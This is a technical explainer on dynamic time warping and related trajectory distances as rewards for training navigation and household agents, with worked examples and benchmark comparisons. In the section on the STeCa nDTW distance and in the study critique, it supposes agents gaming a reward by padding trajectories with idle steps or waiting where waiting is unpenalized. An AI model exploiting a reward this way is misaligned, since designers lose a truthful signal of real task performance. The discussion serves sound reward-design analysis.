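# Dynamic time warping and other trajectory distances as rewards for training agents

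## Agents, trajectories and rewards

A trajectory distance measures how far apart two sequences of states or actions are. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in steps and learns from numerical rewards. A designer who has a reference sequence, usually an expert's, can base the reward on the distance between that sequence and the agent's. One such distance is dynamic time warping (DTW), which pairs up the items of two sequences even when one runs slower than the other. Researchers have used rewards based on trajectory distances for indoor navigation, robot control and language models that carry out tasks through text commands.

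*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from indoor navigation in which an instruction sends an agent down a narrow hall beside an office, out through the exit door, then back round into a bedroom, across it and into a doorway. A shorter route also leads from the starting point to that doorway. An agent that takes the shorter route stops in the right place but skips much of the instruction. An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the agent completed the task, is the same for this agent as for one that walked the whole route.

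Success weighted by path length (SPL), a common efficiency score, favours the short cut. A successful agent gets the full score if it took the shortest possible path, and a lower score the further it travelled beyond that distance. For another winding route, Jain and colleagues computed an SPL of 1.0 for an agent that went straight to the goal and 0.17 for one that stayed close to the route. Their own score, which combines how much of the reference path the agent covered with how well its path length fits that coverage, was 0.23 for the first agent and 0.87 for the second.

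Whether the robot's route matters depends on the task. Someone who wants a document from the printer may not care which corridor the robot used. In a search-and-rescue operation, an example from the same authors, the direct path could take a robot through the part of a building most likely to collapse.

### The parts of the problem

A state is the situation at one step, such as the agent's position and heading. An action is what the agent does in that state. The policy is the rule, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent has observed so far. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, which is an ordered sequence of states, actions or both. The reference trajectory is the sequence the attempt is compared with. Fidelity is how closely an attempt follows the reference, regardless of whether it reaches the goal. A reward may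 arrive at every step or once at the end, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) write that objective for navigation as the probability that the agent's final position lies within a threshold distance of the target. The formula does not include the route. By this standard, the best systems succeed more than 85% of the time in simulated buildings that they did not see in training.

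Four benchmarks supply most of the examples below.

- **Room-to-Room (R2R)**, from Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, puts an agent inside photographic scans of real buildings, where it moves between fixed viewpoints by following a written instruction. Its 7,189 reference paths are all shortest paths, about 10 metres long on average, and an attempt succeeds if it stops near the goal.
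- **Room-for-Room (R4R)** is the winding version, which Jain and colleagues made by joining R2R paths end to start, along with their instructions. A typical reference path there runs for about 20 metres to a goal only 10 metres away by the shortest route.
- **ALFWorld**, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turns six types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, into text games in which the agent reads a description and answers with a command. The agent gets only the goal, because the designers left out the step-by-step instructions that came with the original tasks.
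- **VirtualHome**, from Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018), in *VirtualHome*, contains 2,821 programs in which people spelled out activities such as making coffee, in 11.6 steps on average. A simulated character can act out programs built from the commonest actions in a furnished 3D home.

To collect the instructions in R2R, the most used of these datasets, Anderson and colleagues showed each writer a path and asked for directions to the goal, adding that the robot need not follow exactly that path. A designer who rewards fidelity to this reference path is therefore asking for more than the writers had in mind.

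### How a reward changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods work by trial and error. The agent attempts a task several times with its current policy, and because it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, the attempts differ. Each attempt then receives a reward. For every action in an attempt, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters so that this action becomes more probable in that situation. The method multiplies that direction by a number expressing how well things went, adds up the results, takes a small step and starts again with fresh attempts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives an update that amounts to

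$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \, w_t \, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\alpha$ for the size of the step, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $w_t$ for the number that expresses how good the result was. A positive $w_t$ makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

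The derivative applies only to the policy's probabilities, so the reward does not need to be differentiable. Any program that returns a number can therefore compute a trajectory distance for use as a reward, including one that searches over many ways of pairing two sequences.

Using the raw reward as $w_t$ works badly. Stanford's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* (2025) give the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for its forward speed. Falling on its face counts as forward motion, so the update makes falling more probable. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that an attempt's actions become more probable only if it scores above average. Lambert shows that such a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value.

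Where does the baseline come from? Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains a second network to predict it, and for a language model that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares attempts with each other. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, these earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and attempt $i$ gets the advantage

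$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

In the basic version, every token (word or word fragment) the model wrote in attempt $i$ receives this same advantage. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains language models to use tools while solving mathematics problems, applies the formula to whole trajectories and adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when all rewards are equal.

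For example, suppose one of four attempts succeeds, giving outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. But if we score the same four failures by closeness to a reference, and they get 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the advantages become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The model then learns to produce more attempts like the failure closest to the reference.

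The advantages would have been the same if the scores had been 0.302, 0.301, 0.299 and 0.298, because GRPO discards the absolute level and scale of the rewards and keeps only the order of the attempts and their relative spacing. A distance in awkward units therefore does little harm if it ranks the attempts correctly. However, trivial differences between attempts can produce updates as large as those from substantial differences, and rescaling can't fix a distance that puts the attempts in the wrong order.

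### Copying, outcome and closeness

The oldest use of a demonstration is to copy it. Supervised fine-tuning, which roboticists know as behavioural cloning, raises the probability of each expert action given the expert's history up to that point:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid e_{t-1}) \Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of expert trajectories and $e_{t-1}$ is everything in trajectory $e$ before action $a_t$. *DeepSeekMath* fits this into the same gradient formula as reinforcement learning. Copying amounts to a policy gradient in which the data come from the expert and every action has the same weight of 1.

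Copying is simple and gives a decent starting policy, which is why Jain and colleagues copied demonstrations before turning to rewards. According to the Stanford slides, a copier cannot outperform its demonstrator. It also sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because experts seldom make them. If an agent errs on 5% of steps and any error is fatal, it finishes a 12-step task about 54% of the time and a 30-step task about 21% of the time. These estimates are too pessimistic because real agents can survive some errors, but an error also leaves the agent in a situation that no demonstration covers, where another error becomes more likely. *STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training language-model agents, describes this build-up of small deviations as the central weakness of copying in long tasks.

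In a fairly clean test in ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues trained two identical agents with the same expert policies and the same number of episodes. One copied recorded demonstrations, while the other used DAgger, in which the learner acts for itself and the expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner reaches. After the move from text games to the visual simulator, the copying agent completed 6% of tasks in familiar rooms and 5% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 19% and 10% for the DAgger agent. Both scores are low, partly because of the move to a visual world, but the gap supports the view that agents need experience of their own mistakes.

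With an outcome reward, the agent practises on its own attempts and is free to find a better route than the expert's. But it gets only one number at the end, which doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones, and on hard tasks most attempts earn the same zero. The reward also doesn't depend on the route the agent took to the outcome.

Jain and colleagues trained one agent on R4R with a goal-oriented reward, which gives credit for each step nearer the goal as well as for arrival. This reward gives more feedback than a pure outcome reward, but it likewise does not depend on the route. In unseen buildings the agent scored 20.4 out of 100 on their fidelity measure, and it scored the same when all but the last five tokens of the instruction were removed. A random walker scored 22.3. A second agent, whose reward included the fidelity measure, scored 34.6 with the full instruction and 25.3 with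 only the last five tokens, so it was evidently using the middle of the instruction. The two kinds of agent differed much less on R2R, as one would expect, since its reference paths are already the shortest routes to the goal.

Rewarding closeness therefore lets the agent keep practicing on its own attempts while following the route somewhat more closely. How much it helps is less certain. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, using their own implementation and a reward based on nDTW, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that they derive from DTW. On R4R, the goal-oriented agent succeeded in 28.7% of attempts and the closeness-rewarded agent in 28.5%, while the nDTW score, as a percentage, rose from 26.9 to 30.4. That score should rise because the agent was trained on it. The earlier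 fidelity measure is better evidence because it was not part of this reward, and it rose only from 33.4 to 35.4, compared with a gain of 14 points in the first study. Both studies found an improvement, but its size seems to depend heavily on the reward and the implementation.

Rewarding closeness to a reference trajectory also has drawbacks. It requires a reference for every training task, while an outcome reward requires only a check on the final state. It also rewards the agent for copying the reference's faults and discourages it from improving on the expert.

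### Four kinds of departure

In this example, an expert's reference trajectory for putting a clean mug on a shelf has eight actions: go to the counter, open a drawer, close the drawer, take the mug from the counter, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the shelf, put the mug down. The drawer was empty, so the expert didn't need to open it. Four agents each differ from the reference by two added or omitted actions.

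| Kind of departure | What the agent does differently | Clean mug on the shelf? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Skips the trip to the sink and the cleaning | No |
| Recovery | Picks up a bowl, puts it back, then carries on | Yes |
| Harmless detour | Opens and closes a second drawer | Yes |
| Better route | Leaves the first drawer alone | Yes |

A distance that counts added and missing actions is 2 in all four rows. Other distances would give different numbers, but each would still measure only the size of the departure, not its purpose. Adding an outcome reward separates the mistake from the other three. It does not distinguish the recovery, which a designer may want to encourage, from the detour, which is only tolerable. The better route also still ranks below an exact copy of the expert's trajectory, including its wasted actions.

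Good departures from a reference are not rare either. Puig and colleagues compared all pairs among 69 programs that people had written for making coffee. For each pair, they took the longest sequence of instructions that both programs contained in the same order and divided its length by that of the longer program. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for watching television and 0.04 for cleaning. Many of these programs are presumably sound ways of doing the job, yet with any one of them as the reference, a plain distance would penalize most of the others. Some programs also omit steps, so an agent that included those steps would depart from its reference. When the same researchers asked people to rate 100 of the programs, the raters judged that 28% lacked minor steps and 8% lacked crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

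A reward that treats these cases differently needs information beyond the distance, which can come from the outcome, several references instead of one, or language-model feedback. The STeCa method of Wang and colleagues uses the outcomes of sampled continuations to find the step that went wrong, then has a language model write the reasoning that leads back to the expert's action. A large distance raises the reward for such a correction and lowers it for a successful but roundabout attempt.

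## Computing dynamic time warping and turning it into a score

Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition. People say the same word at different speeds and stretch some sounds more than others, so rescaling one recording to the length of another does not line up their sounds. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, warped the time axes of two recordings until the sounds matched as well as possible, then measured the remaining difference. Trajectories have the same problem. If an agent pauses for one step at a doorway, every later step is one behind the reference, so comparing the two step by step gives differences all the way to the goal.

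### Finding the cheapest alignment

Call the items of the reference trajectory $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and those of the agent's trajectory $q_1, \dots, q_m$. The element cost $\delta(r_i, q_j)$ is a number, zero or above, for how far apart two items are. In navigation it is usually the distance in metres between two positions. An alignment is a list of index pairs $(i, j)$, each matching one reference item with one of the agent's. Müller (2007), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Time Warping*, gives rules for such a list that come down to two:

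- The first pair is $(1, 1)$ and the last is $(n, m)$, so the trajectories match at both ends.
- From each pair to the next, $i$ goes up by 1, or $j$ does, or both do. The alignment therefore keeps the order of both trajectories and skips nothing.

One item may appear in several consecutive pairs, which is how an alignment absorbs differences in speed. DTW is the smallest total cost over all permitted alignments $W$:

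$$\mathrm{DTW}(R, Q) = \min_{W} \sum_{(i,j) \in W} \delta(r_i, q_j).$$

Trying every alignment is hopeless for all but tiny inputs. Two trajectories of ten items each already have 1,462,563 of them. The standard algorithm fills in a table of 100 cells instead. Let $D(i, j)$ be the DTW between the first $i$ items of the reference and the first $j$ items of the attempt. Then

$$D(i, j) = \delta(r_i, q_j) + \min\{D(i-1, j),\; D(i, j-1),\; D(i-1, j-1)\}.$$

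This works because any alignment of these two beginnings has to end with the pair $(i, j)$, and the step rule allows only three choices for the pair before it. In the best alignment, the part up to that earlier pair must also have the smallest possible total, since otherwise replacing it with a better one would lower the overall total.

The algorithm first adds a row and a column numbered zero to the table, setting $D(0,0) = 0$ and their other cells to infinity, which forces the first pair to be $(1,1)$. It then fills in the table row by row, and the last cell, $D(n, m)$, is the DTW distance. Tracing back from that cell, each time to the smallest of the three preceding neighbours, recovers the alignment. The bottom row can also provide a reward at every step, because $D(n, j)$ is the DTW distance between the whole reference and the first $j$ steps of the attempt.

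Each cell requires one element cost and a comparison of three numbers, so the work grows with $n \times m$, or quadratically when both trajectories lengthen together. This is rarely a burden for agents. Comparing an attempt of 500 steps with a reference of 50 points requires 25,000 cells, which take very little computation compared with running the policy network 500 times. Computing the element costs can be the slower part. In a building, the straight line between two positions may go through a wall, so Ilharco and colleagues use the shortest walkable distance and suggest computing it in advance between the points of a grid.

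For much longer sequences, a common shortcut is to fill in only a band of cells around the table's diagonal. Müller warns that the optimal alignment may run outside the band, which can make the result useless. An agent that is lost for a long time and then rejoins the route would produce such an alignment.

### The four-point route

In this example, a reference trajectory on an open floor visits (0,0), (4,0), (8,0) and (12,0), in metres. The element cost is the straight-line distance, and an attempt succeeds if it ends within 3 metres of (12,0).

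One agent follows the route but stops at (8,0). Its table, without the border of infinities, looks like this:

| Reference point | Agent at (0,0) | Agent at (4,0) | Agent at (8,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| (4,0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (8,0) | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| (12,0) | 24 | 12 | 4 |

The cell where both points are at (4,0) has an element cost of 0, and its three neighbours contain 0, 4 and 4, so its value is 0. In the bottom right cell, the two points are 4 metres apart and the smallest neighbouring value is the 0 directly above, so the DTW is 4. Traced back from that cell, the alignment goes up one cell and then diagonally to the start. The agent's final position has to be matched to the last two reference points, and the second match adds 4 metres.

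A second agent reaches (4,0), side-steps to (4,4), returns to (4,0) and finishes the route. Every reference point is at least 4 metres from (4,4), so the DTW is at least 4. It is exactly 4 because the alignment can match the agent's three middle positions with the reference point (4,0), and every other position coincides with its matching reference point. The first agent, which never arrived, has the same DTW.

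Suppose a third agent copies the route but stands still at (4,0) for two extra steps. All three of its positions there match the same reference point at distance zero, so the DTW is 0, just as for an exact copy. This suits speech, where a drawn-out vowel is still the same vowel. But as a reward for an agent, DTW does not penalize delays on the route, so a designer who cares about time has to add something, such as a small penalty per step.

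Waiting off the route, however, increases the DTW distance. If the second agent stays at (4,4) for two extra steps, each adds another 4 metres and the total rises from 4 to 12. The DTW distance between the two side-stepping trajectories is still 0, because they differ only in how long they wait. The direct distance of 12 is more than 4 plus 0, which breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct way. DTW distance is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, and two attempts at zero distance from each other can earn quite different rewards.

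In speech recognition, Sakoe and Chiba found that a very flexible alignment made different words harder to tell apart, so they restricted how far it could stretch either recording. One such restriction in Müller's chapter permits stretching by at most a factor of two. It suits agents poorly because two trajectories whose lengths differ by more than that factor have no permitted alignment, so an attempt that ended very early would be infinitely far from the reference. This variant also lets an alignment skip some items without adding to the distance.

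### Why the minimum needs no smoothing

The minimum in the recurrence has kinks. When a small movement of one point makes a different alignment the cheapest, the derivative of DTW with respect to that point can jump. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, removed the kinks by replacing the minimum with a smooth version,

$$\operatorname{softmin}_\gamma(a, b, c) = -\gamma \log\left(e^{-a/\gamma} + e^{-b/\gamma} + e^{-c/\gamma}\right),$$

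which approaches the ordinary minimum as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero. Both the value and its gradient still take quadratic time. This is the right tool when a network outputs the whole sequence itself, for example a predicted series of positions, and training can push each output directly towards the reference.

Policy-gradient training doesn't need the reward's derivative, because the reward only multiplies the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. A smooth distance would not help unless the environment were differentiable too, because the distance's gradient could not otherwise reach the policy's parameters.

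Smoothing can make the soft-DTW between a trajectory and an exact copy of it negative, because the soft minimum of several zeros is below zero. The size of this offset depends on the trajectory. *Soft-MSM* (2026), a paper on a related alignment measure, describes a standard correction, which subtracts half of each trajectory's soft-DTW with itself from the soft-DTW between the two. A designer using policy gradients can avoid the problem by keeping the ordinary minimum.

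### The nDTW score and SDTW

A DTW of 4 metres means little without knowing how long the route was and how much error the task tolerates. Ilharco and colleagues correct for both. Every reference item takes part in at least one pair, so the total is a sum of at least $|R|$ terms, where $|R|$ is the number of items in the reference. They divide by that number, and by the threshold distance $d_{th}$ that defines success, which removes the units. A negative exponential then turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

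$$\mathrm{nDTW}(R, Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(R, Q)}{|R| \cdot d_{th}}\right).$$

Both agents on the four-point route score $\exp(-4/12)$, or about 0.72. With a threshold of 3 metres, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a DTW distance of about 2.1 metres per reference point, and a score of 0.9 to about 0.3 metres. The same side-step would score 0.94 on a twenty-point reference, because a mistake of a given size lowers the score less when the reference has more points.

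All attempts in a GRPO group have the same reference, so the formula keeps their order by DTW, but the exponential changes the spacing. On the four-point route, DTWs of 4 and 12 become scores of 0.72 and 0.37, while DTWs of 40 and 48 become 0.04 and 0.02. Very bad attempts therefore look almost alike if the group also contains a good one.

Success weighted by nDTW (SDTW), from the same paper, separates the two agents. It equals the nDTW score if the attempt succeeded and zero if it failed. The agent at (8,0) stopped 4 metres from the goal, outside the threshold, so it gets 0, while the side-stepper keeps its 0.72. When every attempt in a group fails, they all score zero, so SDTW has the same weakness as a pure outcome reward. An evaluation doesn't need to combine the path and the endpoint into one score. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), which introduces a dataset for embodied planning, reports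 nDTW for the shape of the path and a separate error for its endpoint.

In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's general-purpose model three times on 100 navigation tasks, without training it for navigation. It succeeded in 244 of the 300 attempts, and the median nDTW among the successes was between 90.3% and 91.0% in each run. But 22 successful attempts scored below 50%. In one of them, the model entered a bedroom, checked the route against the instruction, went back to the kitchen and then found the right bedroom. It stopped 0.7 metres from the goal and scored 27.5%. Among successful attempts in which the model visibly changed its route or movement, the median nDTW ranged from 8.9% to 44.3% across the runs. SDTW would leave these low scores unchanged, so an agent trained on it would receive little reward for a long recovery, even one that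 saved the attempt.

Ilharco and colleagues describe the nDTW score as insensitive to the density of points along a trajectory. This is roughly true only if the density changes in both trajectories together. Suppose an agent walks the four-point route perfectly but the simulator records its position every metre. The recorded positions at 1, 2 and 3 metres lie 1, 2 and 1 metres from the nearest reference point, and the distances are the same on the other two stretches. The DTW is 12, so the perfect walk scores 0.37.

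Resampling both trajectories at the same spacing fixes this, although it can change the ranking. With a point every metre on both, the agent that stopped early scores 0.77 and the side-stepper 0.66, so their tie was partly due to the 4-metre spacing. The agent that failed now ranks higher, which is another reason to use the outcome alongside the distance.

### A different formula under the same name

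In STeCa, Wang and colleagues also compute something they call nDTW. They divide by a length term and stop there, with no exponential, so a lower value is better:

$$d_{\mathrm{nDTW}}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{DTW}(x, y)}{\sqrt{n_x^2 + n_y^2}},$$

where $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of steps in the two trajectories. For the formula they cite Müller's chapter, which contains no such square root, and for the idea of using nDTW they cite *FLAME* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on street navigation in which nDTW is a score and higher is better. A reader who follows the citations thus arrives at a measure that runs in the opposite direction.

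Wang and colleagues give the range of their distance as 0 to 1. That requires element costs of at most 1, and even then most pairs of trajectories cannot get near the top. The shortest permitted alignment advances both indices together for as long as it can, so it has as many pairs as the longer trajectory has steps. If no pair costs more than 1, the DTW can't exceed that number, and

$$d_{\mathrm{nDTW}} \le \frac{\max(n_x, n_y)}{\sqrt{n_x^2 + n_y^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}},$$

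where $\rho$ is the shorter length divided by the longer. For two trajectories of equal length the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. If one is twice as long as the other it is 0.89, and it approaches 1 only when the lengths are wildly different. An eight-action attempt with nothing in common with an eight-action reference therefore gets 0.71, while an equally hopeless attempt of sixteen actions gets 0.89. One of the element costs the authors suggest, cosine distance, can itself reach 2, and with costs that high the result can exceed 1.

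The denominator also includes the attempt's own length, which causes problems. The table gives all the measures for the four-point route. The last column can go above 1 because the element costs here are in metres.

| Attempt | Positions | DTW | nDTW score | SDTW | nDTW distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy with two extra steps at (4,0) | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
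| Stops at (8,0) | 3 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Side-step to (4,4) | 6 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Side-step, then two extra steps at the goal | 8 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Side-step with two extra steps at (4,4) | 8 | 12 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.34 |

The nDTW distance separates the early stopper from the side-stepper, but only because the side-stepper's trajectory is longer. Standing still at the goal lowers the distance again, from 0.55 to 0.45, so an agent rewarded for a small nDTW distance could increase its reward by adding steps that add nothing to the total DTW distance. This is less of a risk in STeCa, which collects its trajectories first and then uses the distance to weight them. The nDTW score is safer as a reward that the agent keeps optimising on new attempts, because it divides only by properties of the reference and the task.

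In Sakoe and Chiba's original version, the normalized distance cannot exceed the largest element cost. Their symmetric form counts the element cost twice for a step that advances both trajectories and once for a step that advances only one. The weights along any alignment therefore add up to $n + m$, and dividing by that sum gives a weighted average. If every element cost is 1, the result is 1 for trajectories of any lengths. The equal-weight recurrence used for both the nDTW score and the nDTW distance lacks this property, and R Documentation's *Step patterns for DTW*, the manual page for a DTW package, lists it as "non-normalizable". The 1978 weighting is the better choice for a distance that runs from 0 to 1, though padding with zero-cost steps lowers that distance too.

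Other formulas are also in use. *EWMBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate robot motion, takes the reciprocal of a normalised DTW, so a perfect copy has no finite score. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts a ratio of costs from 1. The navigation survey by Wang and colleagues still uses Ilharco and colleagues' exponential formula, typically with a threshold of 3 metres. nDTW figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same formula, element cost, threshold and point spacing.

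### Which paths people preferred

Ilharco and colleagues tested whether the nDTW score matches what a person would want from a robot, which this algebra can't establish. They used nine raters and 2,525 samples, grouped into 505 sets of five. Each set showed the five samples as orange paths alongside a blue reference path. They asked the raters to imagine they had told a robot to take the blue path, then rank the orange ones by the question "which of these orange paths would I prefer it to take?"

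A program generated the paths on a slightly irregular grid of 15 by 15 points, with neighbouring points linked. It started at a random point, repeatedly chose another point two or three links away, and joined the chosen points by shortest paths. The researchers compared nDTW with other continuous measures on 1,325 samples, and SDTW with measures that are zero for failures on 1,200. For each human ranking, they checked which of two measures correlated with it better, then counted how often each measure did better, leaving out ties.

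| Rival measure | Closer to the human ranking: DTW measure | Closer to the human ranking: rival |
|---|---|---|
| *Against the nDTW score* | | |
| Coverage weighted by length score (CLS) | 162 | 46 |
| Path length | 242 | 17 |
| Final distance from the goal | 254 | 9 |
| Closest approach to the goal | 255 | 9 |
| Average deviation from the reference | 254 | 12 |
| Largest deviation from the reference | 253 | 12 |
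| *Against SDTW* | | |
| Success | 219 | 16 |
| Passing near the goal at any time | 220 | 14 |
| Success weighted by path length (SPL) | 219 | 17 |
| Success weighted by edit distance | 213 | 26 |

Most of these wins are less impressive than they look, because path length and the two goal distances weren't designed to measure how well one path follows another, and success alone can't rank five attempts that all succeeded. The comparison with CLS, the fidelity measure that Jain and colleagues had proposed earlier the same year, is more informative. The nDTW score was closer to the human ranking in 78% of the untied comparisons, and CLS was closer in the other 46. A margin that large would almost never arise by chance, but the counts don't show how much closer the better measure was in each case.

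Random paths on a grid are a reasonable way to test geometry. The raters could see both paths in full, and nothing else distinguished one orange path from another, so their rankings are good evidence that people care about staying near a route and visiting its parts in order. But the grid had no rooms, doors or hazards, and there was no written instruction, so raters could not distinguish a 4-metre departure that skipped a kitchen mentioned in the instruction from one that only went round a table. The question also made the blue path the command, whereas R2R's instruction writers learned that the robot need not follow the exact path.

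The study did not include trained agents either, whose errors are less random than those in these paths. An agent may repeatedly stop early, or learn to wait wherever waiting isn't penalized. The raters never saw such attempts, so their ratings can't support the scores those attempts receive. The evidence is weaker still for household commands or tool calls, because the score depends on an element cost between actions, which the raters never judged.

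## Choosing a distance for paths and robot motion

DTW is one of several measures for comparing two paths, and each fails to penalise some kind of error. To compare them, suppose that three points, a, b and c, lie 4 metres apart on an open floor, and that the reference trajectory visits a, b, c and then a again. The element cost is the straight-line distance, so the cost between any two of these positions is either 0 or 4 metres.

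### Measures for positions

The simplest measure compares the trajectories step by step and adds up the differences, $\sum_t \delta(r_t, q_t)$. If one trajectory is shorter, its last position can be repeated for the missing steps. An agent that walks the triangle backwards, a-c-b-a, is 8 metres from the reference. But an agent that waits for one step at the start and then copies the reference perfectly is 12 metres away, because three of its steps no longer match the reference. Such a strict measure suits few tasks other than those where timing matters, such as catching a moving object.

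Coverage weighted by length score (CLS), the fidelity measure of Jain and colleagues, does not depend on timing at all. Its first factor is the average coverage of the reference points,

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \exp\left(-\frac{\delta(r, Q)}{d_{th}}\right),$$

where $\delta(r, Q)$ is the distance from $r$ to the agent's nearest position and $d_{th}$ is again the threshold for success. An agent that covers half the reference should walk about half its length, so the second factor compares the agent's path length $L(Q)$ with an expected length $E = \mathrm{PC} \cdot L(R)$:

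$$\mathrm{CLS} = \mathrm{PC} \cdot \frac{E}{E + |E - L(Q)|}.$$

Neither factor depends on the order of the visits. Ilharco and colleagues point out that the routes a-b-c-a and a-c-b-a therefore get the same score, which is a perfect 1 on the triangle. They give the example of a robot told to pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. If the robot goes to the bedroom first, it won't have the newspaper yet.

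Contrary to what Jain and colleagues claim, a path other than the reference can get a perfect CLS score even when the reference never returns to an earlier point. Suppose the reference crosses a diamond from the left corner to the top, down to the bottom and then to the right corner. An agent that visits the bottom before the top covers the same points over the same distance, so it also scores 1. CLS still improved training on R4R, which suggests that agents there seldom made this kind of error.

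The discrete Fréchet distance uses the same alignments as DTW but takes the largest element cost in an alignment instead of the total:

$$F(R, Q) = \min_{W} \max_{(i,j) \in W} \delta(r_i, q_j).$$

The Fréchet distance is 4 metres for an agent that walks the triangle backwards, one that stops at c, one that stands still at b, and one that briefly steps 4 metres outside the triangle. If these four attempts formed a GRPO group, they would all get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. Once an agent has strayed 4 metres, straying 4 metres again doesn't lower its reward either. The Fréchet distance is more useful as a limit than as a reward, for instance when a robot must stay within a metre of a safe route throughout.

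### From a matching to a reward at every step

Much of the work on robot arms uses optimal transport. It treats each trajectory as a set of points that share a total weight of 1 equally, and looks for the cheapest way to move the weight of one set onto the other. A transport plan $\mu$ says how much weight moves between reference item $i$ and agent step $j$, and the cost of the best plan is the Wasserstein distance:

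$$\mathcal{W}(R, Q) = \min_{\mu \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \mu_{ij}\, \delta(r_i, q_j), \qquad \sum_j \mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_i \mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}.$$

The two constraints make every reference item count equally and every step of the attempt count equally.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, use such plans to add rewards to recorded attempts that have none. They first compute the element cost between every state in an attempt and every state in the expert's demonstration. Sinkhorn's algorithm, a fast approximate method that favours plans with the weight spread out, then finds the plan $\mu^*$. Each step pays for the weight that passes through it:

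$$\text{reward}_j = -\sum_i \mu^*_{ij}\, \delta(r_i, q_j).$$

Finally, an exponential brings the result into a range that the learning algorithm handles well. Labelling a million steps takes about a minute. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) shows that, before the exponential, an attempt's rewards add up to minus the Wasserstein distance. A DTW alignment fits the same formula if $\mu^*_{ij}$ is 1 for every pair in the alignment with the smallest total distance and 0 for all others, so that each step is penalized for its distance to the reference items it matches.

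This kind of reward for a step also depends on the agent's other steps, including later ones. On the triangle, an agent that copies the reference gets 0 at every step. Suppose another agent also goes from a to b, then stays there for two more steps. Three quarters of its weight is now at b, where the reference has only one quarter, so half of the total weight must move 4 metres. Spread evenly over the three steps at b, this gives each of them a reward of about −0.67. The two agents did the same thing up to their arrival at b, but the first got 0 for arriving and the second got about −0.67.

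Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, identify this as a source of instability. Many algorithms train a network to predict future reward from the current state and action, but here the same state and action get different rewards in different attempts. Chang and colleagues still reuse rewards from old attempts, arguing that as long as the policy keeps improving, those rewards can only overstate its current distance from the expert. Giving the whole attempt a single reward, as in basic GRPO, removes the problem. Ilharco and colleagues avoid it by rewarding each step for the gain in nDTW score it brings. That gain depends on earlier steps but not later ones.

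### Wrong order, no progress, wrong speed

A transport plan may match any step with any reference item, so the backwards walk round the triangle has a Wasserstein distance of zero. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, give the same counterexample on a grid, where an agent that visits the subgoals in reverse earns as much reward as one that visits them in order.

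Chang and colleagues partly fix this by comparing pairs of successive states. A move from a to b no longer matches a move from b to a, so the backwards walk now has a positive distance. But the routes a-b-a-c-a and a-c-a-b-a contain the same moves in a different order, so the optimal transport distance between them is still zero.

The agents learned from a single expert trajectory, without seeing the expert's actions. They reached 95% to 105% of the expert's return on four simulated bodies that hop, walk or run, and 74% on a humanoid. The order over longer stretches probably mattered so little because a gait repeats the same few movements.

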